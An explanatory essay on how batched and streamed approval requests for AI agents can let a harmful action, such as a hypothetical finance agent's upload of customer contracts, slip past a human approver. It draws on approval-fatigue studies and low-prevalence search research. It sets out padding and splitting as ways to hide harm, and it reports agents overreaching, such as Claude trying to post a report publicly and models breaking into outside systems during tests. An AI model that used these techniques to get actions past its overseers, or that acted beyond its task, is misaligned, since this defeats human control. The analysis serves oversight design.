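# Hiding a harmful action in a batch of routine approval requests

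## How approvals are batched and what can go wrong

An approval is permission that one party must get from another before acting. In bookkeeping, for example, one clerk enters a payment and a second releases it. Many AI agents now need approvals too. These agents are programs that use a language model to plan a step, act through software tools, observe the outcome and repeat. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that the software around the model can include approval checkpoints, which limit how much the agent does by itself. A checkpoint protects against harm only if the reviewer looks at the request. When requests arrive by the hundred, the reviewer looks at each one less closely and can approve a harmful one with the rest.

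In a hypothetical company, the finance department uses an agent to close the books each month. At the end of September, the agent submits 100 operations to an accountant, who has to approve or reject them. Sixty are file operations (renaming scanned invoices, sorting them into supplier folders, archiving old reports) and forty are payments to suppliers. Ninety-nine are routine and harmless, but one of the file operations copies a folder of customer contracts to a storage account outside the company. On the accountant's screen, it takes up one line, like the others.

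The agent here is the requester, which asks for permission to act, and the accountant is the approver, who allows or refuses. Requesters can also be people or ordinary programs, and an approver can be a model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, use an automated check by default on most paid plans. A batch is several requests settled by one decision. A stream is a run of similar requests that arrive one after another, each with its own decision. The same 100 operations can form a batch or a stream, depending on the design of the approval screen.

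The upload is a consequential item, meaning a request whose approval would cause serious or irreversible harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) grades actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they do if they are wrong. Renaming an invoice is easy to undo and does little damage. A payment to the wrong supplier costs money, but the company can ask for it back. The upload can't be undone, because no command can retrieve the contracts once a stranger has a copy. Prevalence is the share of harmful items in a batch or stream, which here is one in a hundred.

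### Four ways of saving decisions

The simplest way to batch approvals is to let a person approve a whole list with one click. TanStack's *Multiple Interrupts*, a documentation page for web developers, has an example similar to the accountant's, in which a model has queued several money transfers. Each transfer shows its amount and recipient and has its own two buttons, and an "Approve all" button appears below the list.

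A list of requests becomes a batch only when one decision covers them all. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a default mode in which the agent pauses once and lists every call that needs review, but the software still expects a separate decision for each call, in the same order. (LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, now recommends a separate pause for every call in new agents.) A developer could easily add a single button that submits "approve" for every call on the list. If there were 100 calls, the log would then contain 100 decisions, although the accountant had made only one.

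In a stream, the agent stops before every operation and the accountant answers 100 prompts. Claude Code has a mode like this, called Manual. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how one instruction to rework a program's login module can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command or call to another service. The approver still formally decides on every operation, but repetitive requests take less thought, because the thirtieth rename looks like the twenty-ninth and the approver can answer it the same way.

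When users approve a plan, they make their decision before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent that works in a web browser, explains that the plan names the websites the agent will use and the approach it will take. After the user clicks "Approve plan", the agent acts alone within those limits, though it still asks before certain sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The finance agent's plan might be to file the invoices, pay the approved suppliers and archive the old reports. The accountant can judge that in half a minute, perhaps better than she would judge 100 lines. But the plan she sees says "archive" and doesn't mention the upload, so the agent, or the software that holds it to the plan, decides later whether copying contracts to an outside account counts as archiving.

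The last way is a standing "always allow" rule. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, answering "Yes, don't ask again" to a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) in Claude Code permanently allows that command in that project folder. The same answer to a file edit lasts until the session ends. Users can also write rules with wildcards, so that one line covers every command beginning with a given word. A standing rule is in effect an open-ended batch, because it approves requests that nobody has written yet. If the accountant allowed all file copying in March, she won't be asked about the upload in September. Wang and colleagues note that each such click widens what the agent may do, and that users rarely narrow it again. Some rules cover almost everything from the start. For example, permission to run any Python script lets the agent do whatever a script can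 do. Anthropic suspends rules this broad while its automated check is on.

### Why organisations batch

The obvious reason to batch approvals is to save time. If the accountant spends thirty seconds on each of a hundred operations, the check takes fifty minutes, and the agent sits idle until she finishes. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, relays Anthropic's study of its own staff. The 80% figure is for interactive sessions.

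Prompts also interrupt whatever the approver was doing. Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Fortin quotes an engineer who compared the work to minding small children, who cry as loudly for help with a drink as over a bleeding finger. Reviewing a single list at a set time is easier than answering a hundred pop-ups.

A less obvious benefit of batching is consistency. If the accountant sees all forty payments in one table, she can hold them to the same standard and notice two with the same invoice number, or one that is ten times the supplier's usual bill. These are harder to spot when payments arrive one at a time, because she has to remember payment 7 when she gets to payment 31. The benefit depends on her reading the table and on the items being alike, so it is small for a list that mixes renames, payments and an upload.

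Asking for approval of each action separately is also risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn on a mode that allows every action without asking, because otherwise they would face hundreds of prompts per session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the approver's attention as limited, so a prompt about a harmless rename leaves less attention for one about a harmful upload. Engineers call this decline in attention approval fatigue. On this view, the designer has to decide where the approver's limited attention should go, and a well-made batch may direct it better than a stream of separate prompts.

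A badly made batch of requests shifts control from the approver to the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy grants it. The finance department's manual may require a human decision on every payment, but if the accountant approves them without reading, the agent is deciding which payments to make.

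### Padding and splitting

The 99 harmless operations are padding, which means they surround a harmful request and make it harder to notice. Ordinary month-end work has the same effect on the accountant's attention as decoys added deliberately.

With padding, one item contains all of the harm. If a colleague showed the accountant only the upload request and gave her five minutes to read it, she would see that it sends a folder of contracts to an outside account, and she would refuse. The request contains the information she needs, but she doesn't give it enough attention when it is in the list.

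Splitting means dividing a harmful act into requests that each look acceptable alone. Suppose the agent asks one month to copy the contracts into a shared project folder, and the next month to give an outside consultant access to that folder. The company's rules allow both. The accountant could study either request carefully and find nothing wrong with it. She needs cumulative review, which judges a request together with what earlier requests have done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the approval screen should assemble that history, since reviewers otherwise have to reconstruct it themselves. Smaller batches and slower reading help against padding but do almost nothing against splitting, so a later section covers splitting separately.

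*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* observes that approval prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it covers any code inside the script. This resembles splitting but belongs with padding, because the harm still sits in a single item. A careful reviewer who opens the script would find it, but reading only the line on the screen may not be enough.

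### Who is behind the harmful item

The upload could have reached the accountant's list in several ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. An outside attacker could also have submitted the request directly.

- An outside attacker has taken over the agent's account, or an employee's, and enters the upload among the real work.
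- The agent has read text that hijacked it. This is prompt injection: somebody plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them in place of the user's. One of the scanned invoices might contain such a text.
- The agent exceeds its task. It wants to finish the archiving, the company's own drive is full, and it picks another place to put the files. Anthropic reports a close relative of this from its own offices, where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped it.
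- The agent makes an honest mistake and takes the outside account for one of the company's.
- The model has aims of its own and wants the contracts outside.

The last possibility is the most disputed. In describing auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It judged the behaviour reckless and the models' reasoning biased towards continuing, but found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what they had done. By that assessment, the incidents are severe cases of an agent exceeding its task. Anthropic was assessing its own models, however, and has engaged the outside evaluator METR to investigate.

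The accountant should refuse the upload in all five cases, but the cause makes a great difference to how the batch is put together. An agent that overreaches or makes a mistake does not choose the other 99 items to hide the bad one. The upload lands wherever the work happened to put it, under whatever description the agent would normally write. An outside attacker chooses what surrounds the harmful item, how its description reads and when it arrives, and a model with its own aims could do the same. Prompt injection falls somewhere between. The person who planted the text usually didn't know what else the agent would submit that day, but a hijacked agent does know, and it may arrange the batch on that person's behalf. A defender who can't rule out deliberate arrangement should treat the contents of the batch as the requester's choice.

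### Misses, false alarms and the approver's threshold

An approver can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | Approver allows it | Approver refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | Miss | Correct refusal |
| Harmless item | Correct approval | False alarm |

If the accountant approves all 100 items, her accuracy is 99%, but her miss rate is 100% because she approved the only harmful one. If she refuses them all, she has no misses but 99 false alarms. Accuracy alone is therefore close to useless when harmful items are rare, and a fair test of an approver reports both misses and false alarms.

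An approver can err by approving a harmful item or by refusing a harmless one. Researchers who study detection distinguish two factors that determine how many of each error she makes. Sensitivity is how well she can tell harmful items from harmless ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of harm she wants before she refuses.

Suppose she gives every operation a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The renames get a 1, and three payments to new suppliers get a 6. The upload gets a 5, because she doesn't recognise the account name but archive operations often have odd names. If she refuses anything that scores 7 or more, she has no false alarms but misses the upload. If she lowers the threshold to 5, she catches the upload but also holds up three honest payments. Lowering the threshold changes her criterion but doesn't make her any better at telling the items apart. Now suppose the screen shows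 in plain words that the destination is outside the company. The upload's score rises to 9 and the payments stay at 6. Her sensitivity has increased, so she can return the threshold to 7 and catch the upload without delaying the payments.

People can easily mistake the first kind of change for the second. A new approval screen that halves the misses may have done so by making people refuse more of everything, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* states that an interface that works through blanket rejection has not succeeded. A single button for the whole list shifts the criterion toward approval. If the accountant can only approve all 100 operations or send them all back, her doubt about one has to outweigh the delay to the other 99 while forty suppliers wait to be paid.

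## How often people catch a dangerous request from an AI agent

Anthropic ran the most direct test of human approvers before it made automated checking the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

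Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If the accountant's 100 operations arrived one at a time and the upload came eightieth, she would have about a one in twenty chance of stopping it at the late-session rate.

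That estimate is rough because the testers' situation differed from hers. They worked on an artificial project with nothing of their own to lose, and people may read more carefully when a mistake could delete their own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was plainly dangerous, whereas the upload looks like one more archive operation. The first difference could make her more likely than the testers to catch the request, and the other two could make her less likely, but nobody has measured how large these effects are.

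The decline within sessions is also hard to interpret. Testers who clicked quickly would have got through more prompts, so those who met the dangerous command after 50 others may have been hastier from the start. Placing the command at random would deal with this, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the position. It also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Without that false alarm rate, the drop could mean that testers got worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, or only that they became more willing to approve any command.

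Every tester in Anthropic's study decided on one prompt at a time, so the study can't show how batch size affects misses. Approvers might miss more in a batch, because one click decides many requests, or fewer, because they read the list once while still fresh.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main result, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real", but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. He also reproduced Anthropic's chart, whose caption describes the participants as "paid developers", while the article calls them "paid professional testers". The difference matters a little because developers should recognise a dangerous shell command more readily than app testers. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication, which would also be useful because Anthropic had a product decision to defend.

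### Tests in which harmful requests are common

Other experimenters have found much higher catch rates. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. But the players knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Wauters points out that threats are rare in ordinary work.

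The game tests whether people can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one, and most of the time they can. The players and commands differed from Anthropic's, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger if they had stopped to read.

Some players did well only by refusing many commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a harmless command that clears old build files 45% of the time. Seven percent of players approved everything.

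The type of threat mattered too. Players missed 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands but 35.0% of those that reached beyond the task, for example to read stored credentials. They did worst on a command with a familiar name that runs a script kept in the project, approving it 64.7% of the time. Unlike the approver of the setup script described in the previous section, who never sees its contents, these players had a history panel just above the prompt showing that the script sent data to an outside address.

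What an approval prompt shows can matter as much as the approver's attention. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% for people who saw the exact details of the action, and 32.5% for people who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log. A fourth group saw the same facts with the combined effect of the steps stated in one place, and approved 24.2%. In two thirds of the unsafe requests, the harm depended on earlier steps, so even an attentive reader could not have found it in the short prompt.

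The better screens reduced approvals of harmless requests, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the combined statement, and increased the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. Only 20 people used each screen, so the differences between neighbouring designs are uncertain.

| Test | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
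| Anthropic, coding session | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Wauters, timed game | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, short prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| The same experiment, combined effect shown | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |

People who are busy with a task and have no reason to expect an attack do about as badly as Anthropic's testers. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of CVs, and an assistant the researchers had secretly compromised. Participants had no approval button. To measure whether they had noticed the attack, the researchers asked them afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

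Only 8.6% of participants noticed something when they saw just a disclaimer at the start, compared with 25.0% when an alert interrupted the task if the output looked suspicious. Technical professionals noticed slightly less often than other people (6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer). Expertise didn't appear to help, but the gap is too small to prove that it hurts, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes.

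### Approval rates in ordinary use

In real sessions, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had put the figure at 93% in March 2026. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people click without reading, though Anthropic suggests that many do. An accountant who reviewed 100 operations perfectly would still approve 99 of them if only one were harmful. The 97% looks bad mainly because of the swapped-prompt experiment, which shows what happens when one of the requests is dangerous.

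The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, thirteen times the rate at which they reject single actions. A plan is also a bundle, since one decision covers many later actions, so this suggests that bundling doesn't always make people less careful.

Part of the gap could arise because a plan contains more actions to object to. Suppose users object to any given action 3% of the time, as they do with single prompts, and reject a plan if they object to anything in it. They would then reject a plan with 16 independent actions about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). Real plans don't consist of independent actions, and users don't see every action in advance, so the calculation only shows that users could reject plans more often than single prompts while paying the same attention to each action.

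People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A developer may send a plan back because it uses the wrong library or because she has thought of something to add. Rejecting a plan is easy because no work has started, while refusing a prompt in the middle of a job holds up the work.

The form of a plan may also help people catch a dangerous request, because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while the user is thinking about what she wants. Who sees plans may matter too, since people who ask an agent for a plan before it acts have already decided to look at one.

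The usage data therefore count against the claim that any bundling lowers scrutiny. They don't show that people catch harmful steps inside plans, because Anthropic did not repeat its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan. People can also push back often while still following the agent on decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. The agent's preference clearly had a large influence, though agreeing wasn't necessarily a mistake, since such choices often have more than one reasonable answer.

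### Rules that replace the prompts

The approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. By a broader count, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in that mode, where a dangerous command may run without anyone being asked to approve it.

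*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of file mishaps, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, someone had switched off the approval prompt, so the agent's actions went through automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports fall under both). These counts show that switched-off prompts often contribute to file mishaps, but they can't show how often users miss a dangerous request, because every report concerns something that went wrong.

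Rules could in principle make people safer instead, by letting them decide calmly in advance what an agent may never do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, including reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old timesheet and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

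One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked |
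|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model happened to send all seven overreaching actions to the person, so the middle row measures human decisions too.

Standing rules protected participants least, mainly because most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. The 35 people in that group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. The clearest case is private information, where a "never" rule would have stopped every overreach in this simulation without hindering the task, yet 23 of the 35 people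 chose "ask".

This explains why the rules added little, but not why these participants did worse. A rule that only requires the agent to ask should leave people about as safe as having no rule, but they approved more of the requests they saw. Some of that is a selection effect, because anyone who chose "never" for a category had already removed the requests they were most likely to refuse. But selection can't fully explain the difference, because even after counting every automatic block, about 60% of the overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually.

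Yan's design can't identify the rest. People who had just written rules may have felt that precautions were in place and taken a prompt as confirmation that the system was working. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, and nobody's money was at stake. The overreaching actions were much milder than a dangerous shell command, and nearly everyone in all three groups allowed the assistant to phone the airport. Yan recruited some of the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the randomly assigned participants alone gave a similar result. The rules group's difference from approval of every action held up after correction for multiple comparisons, but its difference from automated review did not. The results don't transfer directly to coding agents, whose users mostly write rules that remove the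 approval request.

### Habituation or justified trust

People might approve more requests over time because they have stopped checking, or because the agent has proved reliable. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens as something is seen repeatedly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for it among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

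The approval rate was 27.9% in the tenth of reviews where the reviewer had done the fewest such reviews before, and 42.4% in the tenth where the reviewer had done the most. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when the researchers compared the early and late halves of each reviewer's own history. Just over half of the reviewers became more likely to approve, and 28% became less likely.

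Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation. Submissions stayed about the same size, so reviewers weren't getting easier work in that sense. People also didn't become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut back their comments the most.

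The drop in comments is weaker evidence of less careful reading than it seems, because a reviewer also writes fewer comments when she finds less to complain about. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue was longer. To tell whether reviewers became less careful or the code improved, someone would have to count the faults that later surfaced in the approved code.

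Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters knew the command was dangerous. A tester may have stopped reading because the agent had a good record, but approving that command was still a mistake. In practice, trust and habituation may not be competing explanations, because fifty harmless requests are good evidence that the next one is harmless and also get the approver used to clicking.

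dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. The study found that experienced users were more likely to let the agent proceed without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. This is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, but it gives little protection against the accountant's upload, which may finish before anyone interrupts.

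### The reasons people give

Two interview studies from October 2026 suggest that people often know they are reading less. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, a third skim the requests, and a fifth approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster, and one more described shipping code unread because it was due in three hours.

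Some respondents had better reason to relax because they ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do limited damage, and saved their attention for requests that reached outside it. Most respondents (77%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Neither habit would catch the accountant's upload if its line on the screen looked like ordinary archiving.

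Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. They were a different group from Anthropic's testers and may be right about themselves, but the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is a reason to discount what people report about their own care. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. An approver who has clicked "allow" thirty times may only have been tired and wanted to get on with her work, and software that turned those clicks into a standing rule would keep approving similar requests without asking her.

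In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked its work less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when the system had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, but one participant realised how little they had been checking only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then gave 36 programmers tasks in which an agent's code sometimes contained a fault that the automatic tests didn't catch. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 faults. For 34 of the 43 faults they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking approvers whether they were sure would have caught few of the missed faults.

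A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed the hidden fault 12 times out of 24 when it came immediately after a task whose tests had failed, but only once in 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

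## Why rare harmful items are missed

Players of the browser game caught far more of the threats than Anthropic's testers did. The two tests differed in many ways, including that threats were common in the game and rare in the coding sessions. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked at a long series of cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed bags, and pressed one key if they saw a tool, such as a hammer, and another if they didn't. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

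Professionals show the effect at work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, so cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. A special session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

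The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The accountant may find a duplicate invoice every month and still be bad at spotting an upload of contracts, because she has never seen one.

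### When to refuse and when to stop looking

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains the misses with two thresholds. The first is how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target. The second, the quitting threshold, is how long they search before deciding there is nothing to find. When targets become rare, people need more evidence and stop searching sooner.

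With a high criterion, the accountant reads the line about the upload, finds the account name slightly odd and lets it pass. With a low quitting threshold, she stops reading at line 60 and never sees it. A warning label on the upload could help in the first case but not the second.

Wolfe and Van Wert found that when targets were rarer, people answered "no target" faster but took about as long to find a target that was there. Eye tracking also shows that people look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

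People also differ a great deal in how soon they stop searching. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. The students who spent longer on displays without a T were much better at finding rare Ts (the correlation was 0.79). A compulsory delay before "Approve all" may not help, though, because an approver who has already decided can spend the extra time waiting for the button. Peltier and Becker list forced slower responses among the remedies that other researchers had tried without success.

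The quitting threshold is the more disputed half of the account. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it as the explanation for the effect in searches where the display keeps changing. This may matter for a stream of approval prompts, where the reviewer has no long list to abandon halfway.

Another possibility is that people see the target but press the usual key out of habit. In one early experiment, the effect of rarity disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Peltier and Becker report that neither they nor another group could replicate this, and that one of the original researchers later found the effect himself. An undo button is still useful for slips, but it probably wouldn't recover most misses.

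### What 62 comparisons show

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of displays contained a target with one in which 40–60% did. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of displays.

People used a much stricter criterion for calling something a target when targets were rare. The difference was 1.80 standard deviations (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is very large for a psychological effect. The sign is negative because Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence value from the other one. Sensitivity hardly differed (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

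A criterion shift can appear in these statistics even when people never looked at the target. An accountant who reads only half of a list will flag fewer harmful lines and fewer harmless ones, as would an accountant who reads every line but needs more evidence before flagging one.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so a company shouldn't assume that an experienced approver is immune. The shift was larger when prevalence differed more between the two conditions. It was also 0.97 standard deviations larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right.

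The evidence for the feedback result is weaker than the evidence for the main one. Its confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, and it was one of only two significant results among 24 regressions, where chance would produce about one. The main reason to believe it is that separate experiments, which varied feedback directly, had consistent results.

Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which is a sign of publication bias, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the more likely cause. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the other publications didn't report enough data. Neither problem is likely to reverse a shift this large, but the true average could well be smaller than 1.80.

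### The best threshold for a rational approver

Even an alert, careful approver can miss rare harmful items. If her employer counts every error equally, the policy that minimizes her errors will miss most harmful items. Signal detection theory shows how large this effect is.

Suppose each operation gives the accountant some amount of evidence of harm. The amounts follow one bell curve for harmless operations and another for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is her sensitivity, d′. She refuses every operation whose evidence is above her criterion, c, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

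Let p be the prevalence of harmful operations. She should refuse an operation when approving it has the higher expected cost. With equal costs for a miss and a false alarm, she is at the tipping point when harmful and harmless are equally likely, given what she has seen. Evidence at a distance c above the midpoint is e^(d′c) times as likely to come from a harmful operation as from a harmless one. At the tipping point, this ratio has to cancel the prior odds against harm, (1 − p)/p, so the best criterion is

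c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The share of harmful operations she catches is then Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, she divides the odds by k before taking the logarithm. For an accountant with a sensitivity of 2, the results are:

| Harmful share | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Harmful items caught | Harmless items refused |
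|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | about 0 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and care are the same in every row. When harmful items fall from half of the total to 1%, the policy that makes the fewest errors goes from catching most of them to catching one in ten.

Reading the operations also achieves little by this standard. If 100 of 10,000 operations are harmful, an accountant who uses the best criterion makes about 95 errors (90 misses and 5 false alarms), compared with 100 if she approves everything without looking. Avoiding five errors is little reason to read 10,000 lines, especially when her manager wants the list back quickly. Padding the batch therefore works even on a rational approver if her employer rewards her for accuracy or speed.

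The remedy in the last row is to treat a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm. That is realistic for leaked contracts, since delaying a rename does almost no harm. But the ratio has to rise as harmful operations become rarer. If only one operation in 10,000 is harmful, a ratio of 100 again gives a hit rate of about 10%, and it takes a ratio of 10,000 to get back to 84%. A requester who can freely add harmless operations can keep lowering the share that is harmful, which raises the ratio needed.

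To catch 84% this way, the accountant must also refuse about 16 of the 99 harmless operations. Better information would reduce both kinds of error. If a clearer screen raised her sensitivity from 2 to 4, then with the same cost ratio of 100 she would catch 98% of the harmful operations and refuse only 2% of the harmless ones.

People shift less than an ideal approver would under the formula. The volunteers who missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures had one would have a sensitivity of about 2.95 if they made false alarms equally often. With that sensitivity, the policy that makes the fewest errors at 1% prevalence would miss about 53% of the tools. The volunteers missed only 30%, so they were too cautious if all errors count equally.

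People search more carefully for rare items when more is at stake, though perhaps not carefully enough. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but that prevalence influenced people more than reward when the two conflicted. Kunar and colleagues found that people without medical training missed fewer cancers in mammograms after reading about the medical importance of the task.

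People's beliefs about their own errors have a similar influence. In another experiment, Kunar and colleagues showed people 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. They falsely told one group that most people miss 20% of cancers and that this group was missing about 40%. The group then missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but it made more false alarms and was no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect.

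### When rare harm makes people stricter

Some experiments have found the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. One of them, reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), closely resembles an approval queue. In it, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies. The proposals averaged 25 words and appeared one at a time, without a time limit.

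At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. For half of the students, that share then fell in steps to about 4%. As unethical proposals became rare, these students widened their idea of what counted as unethical and became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching. The other students, for whom the share stayed the same, did not change.

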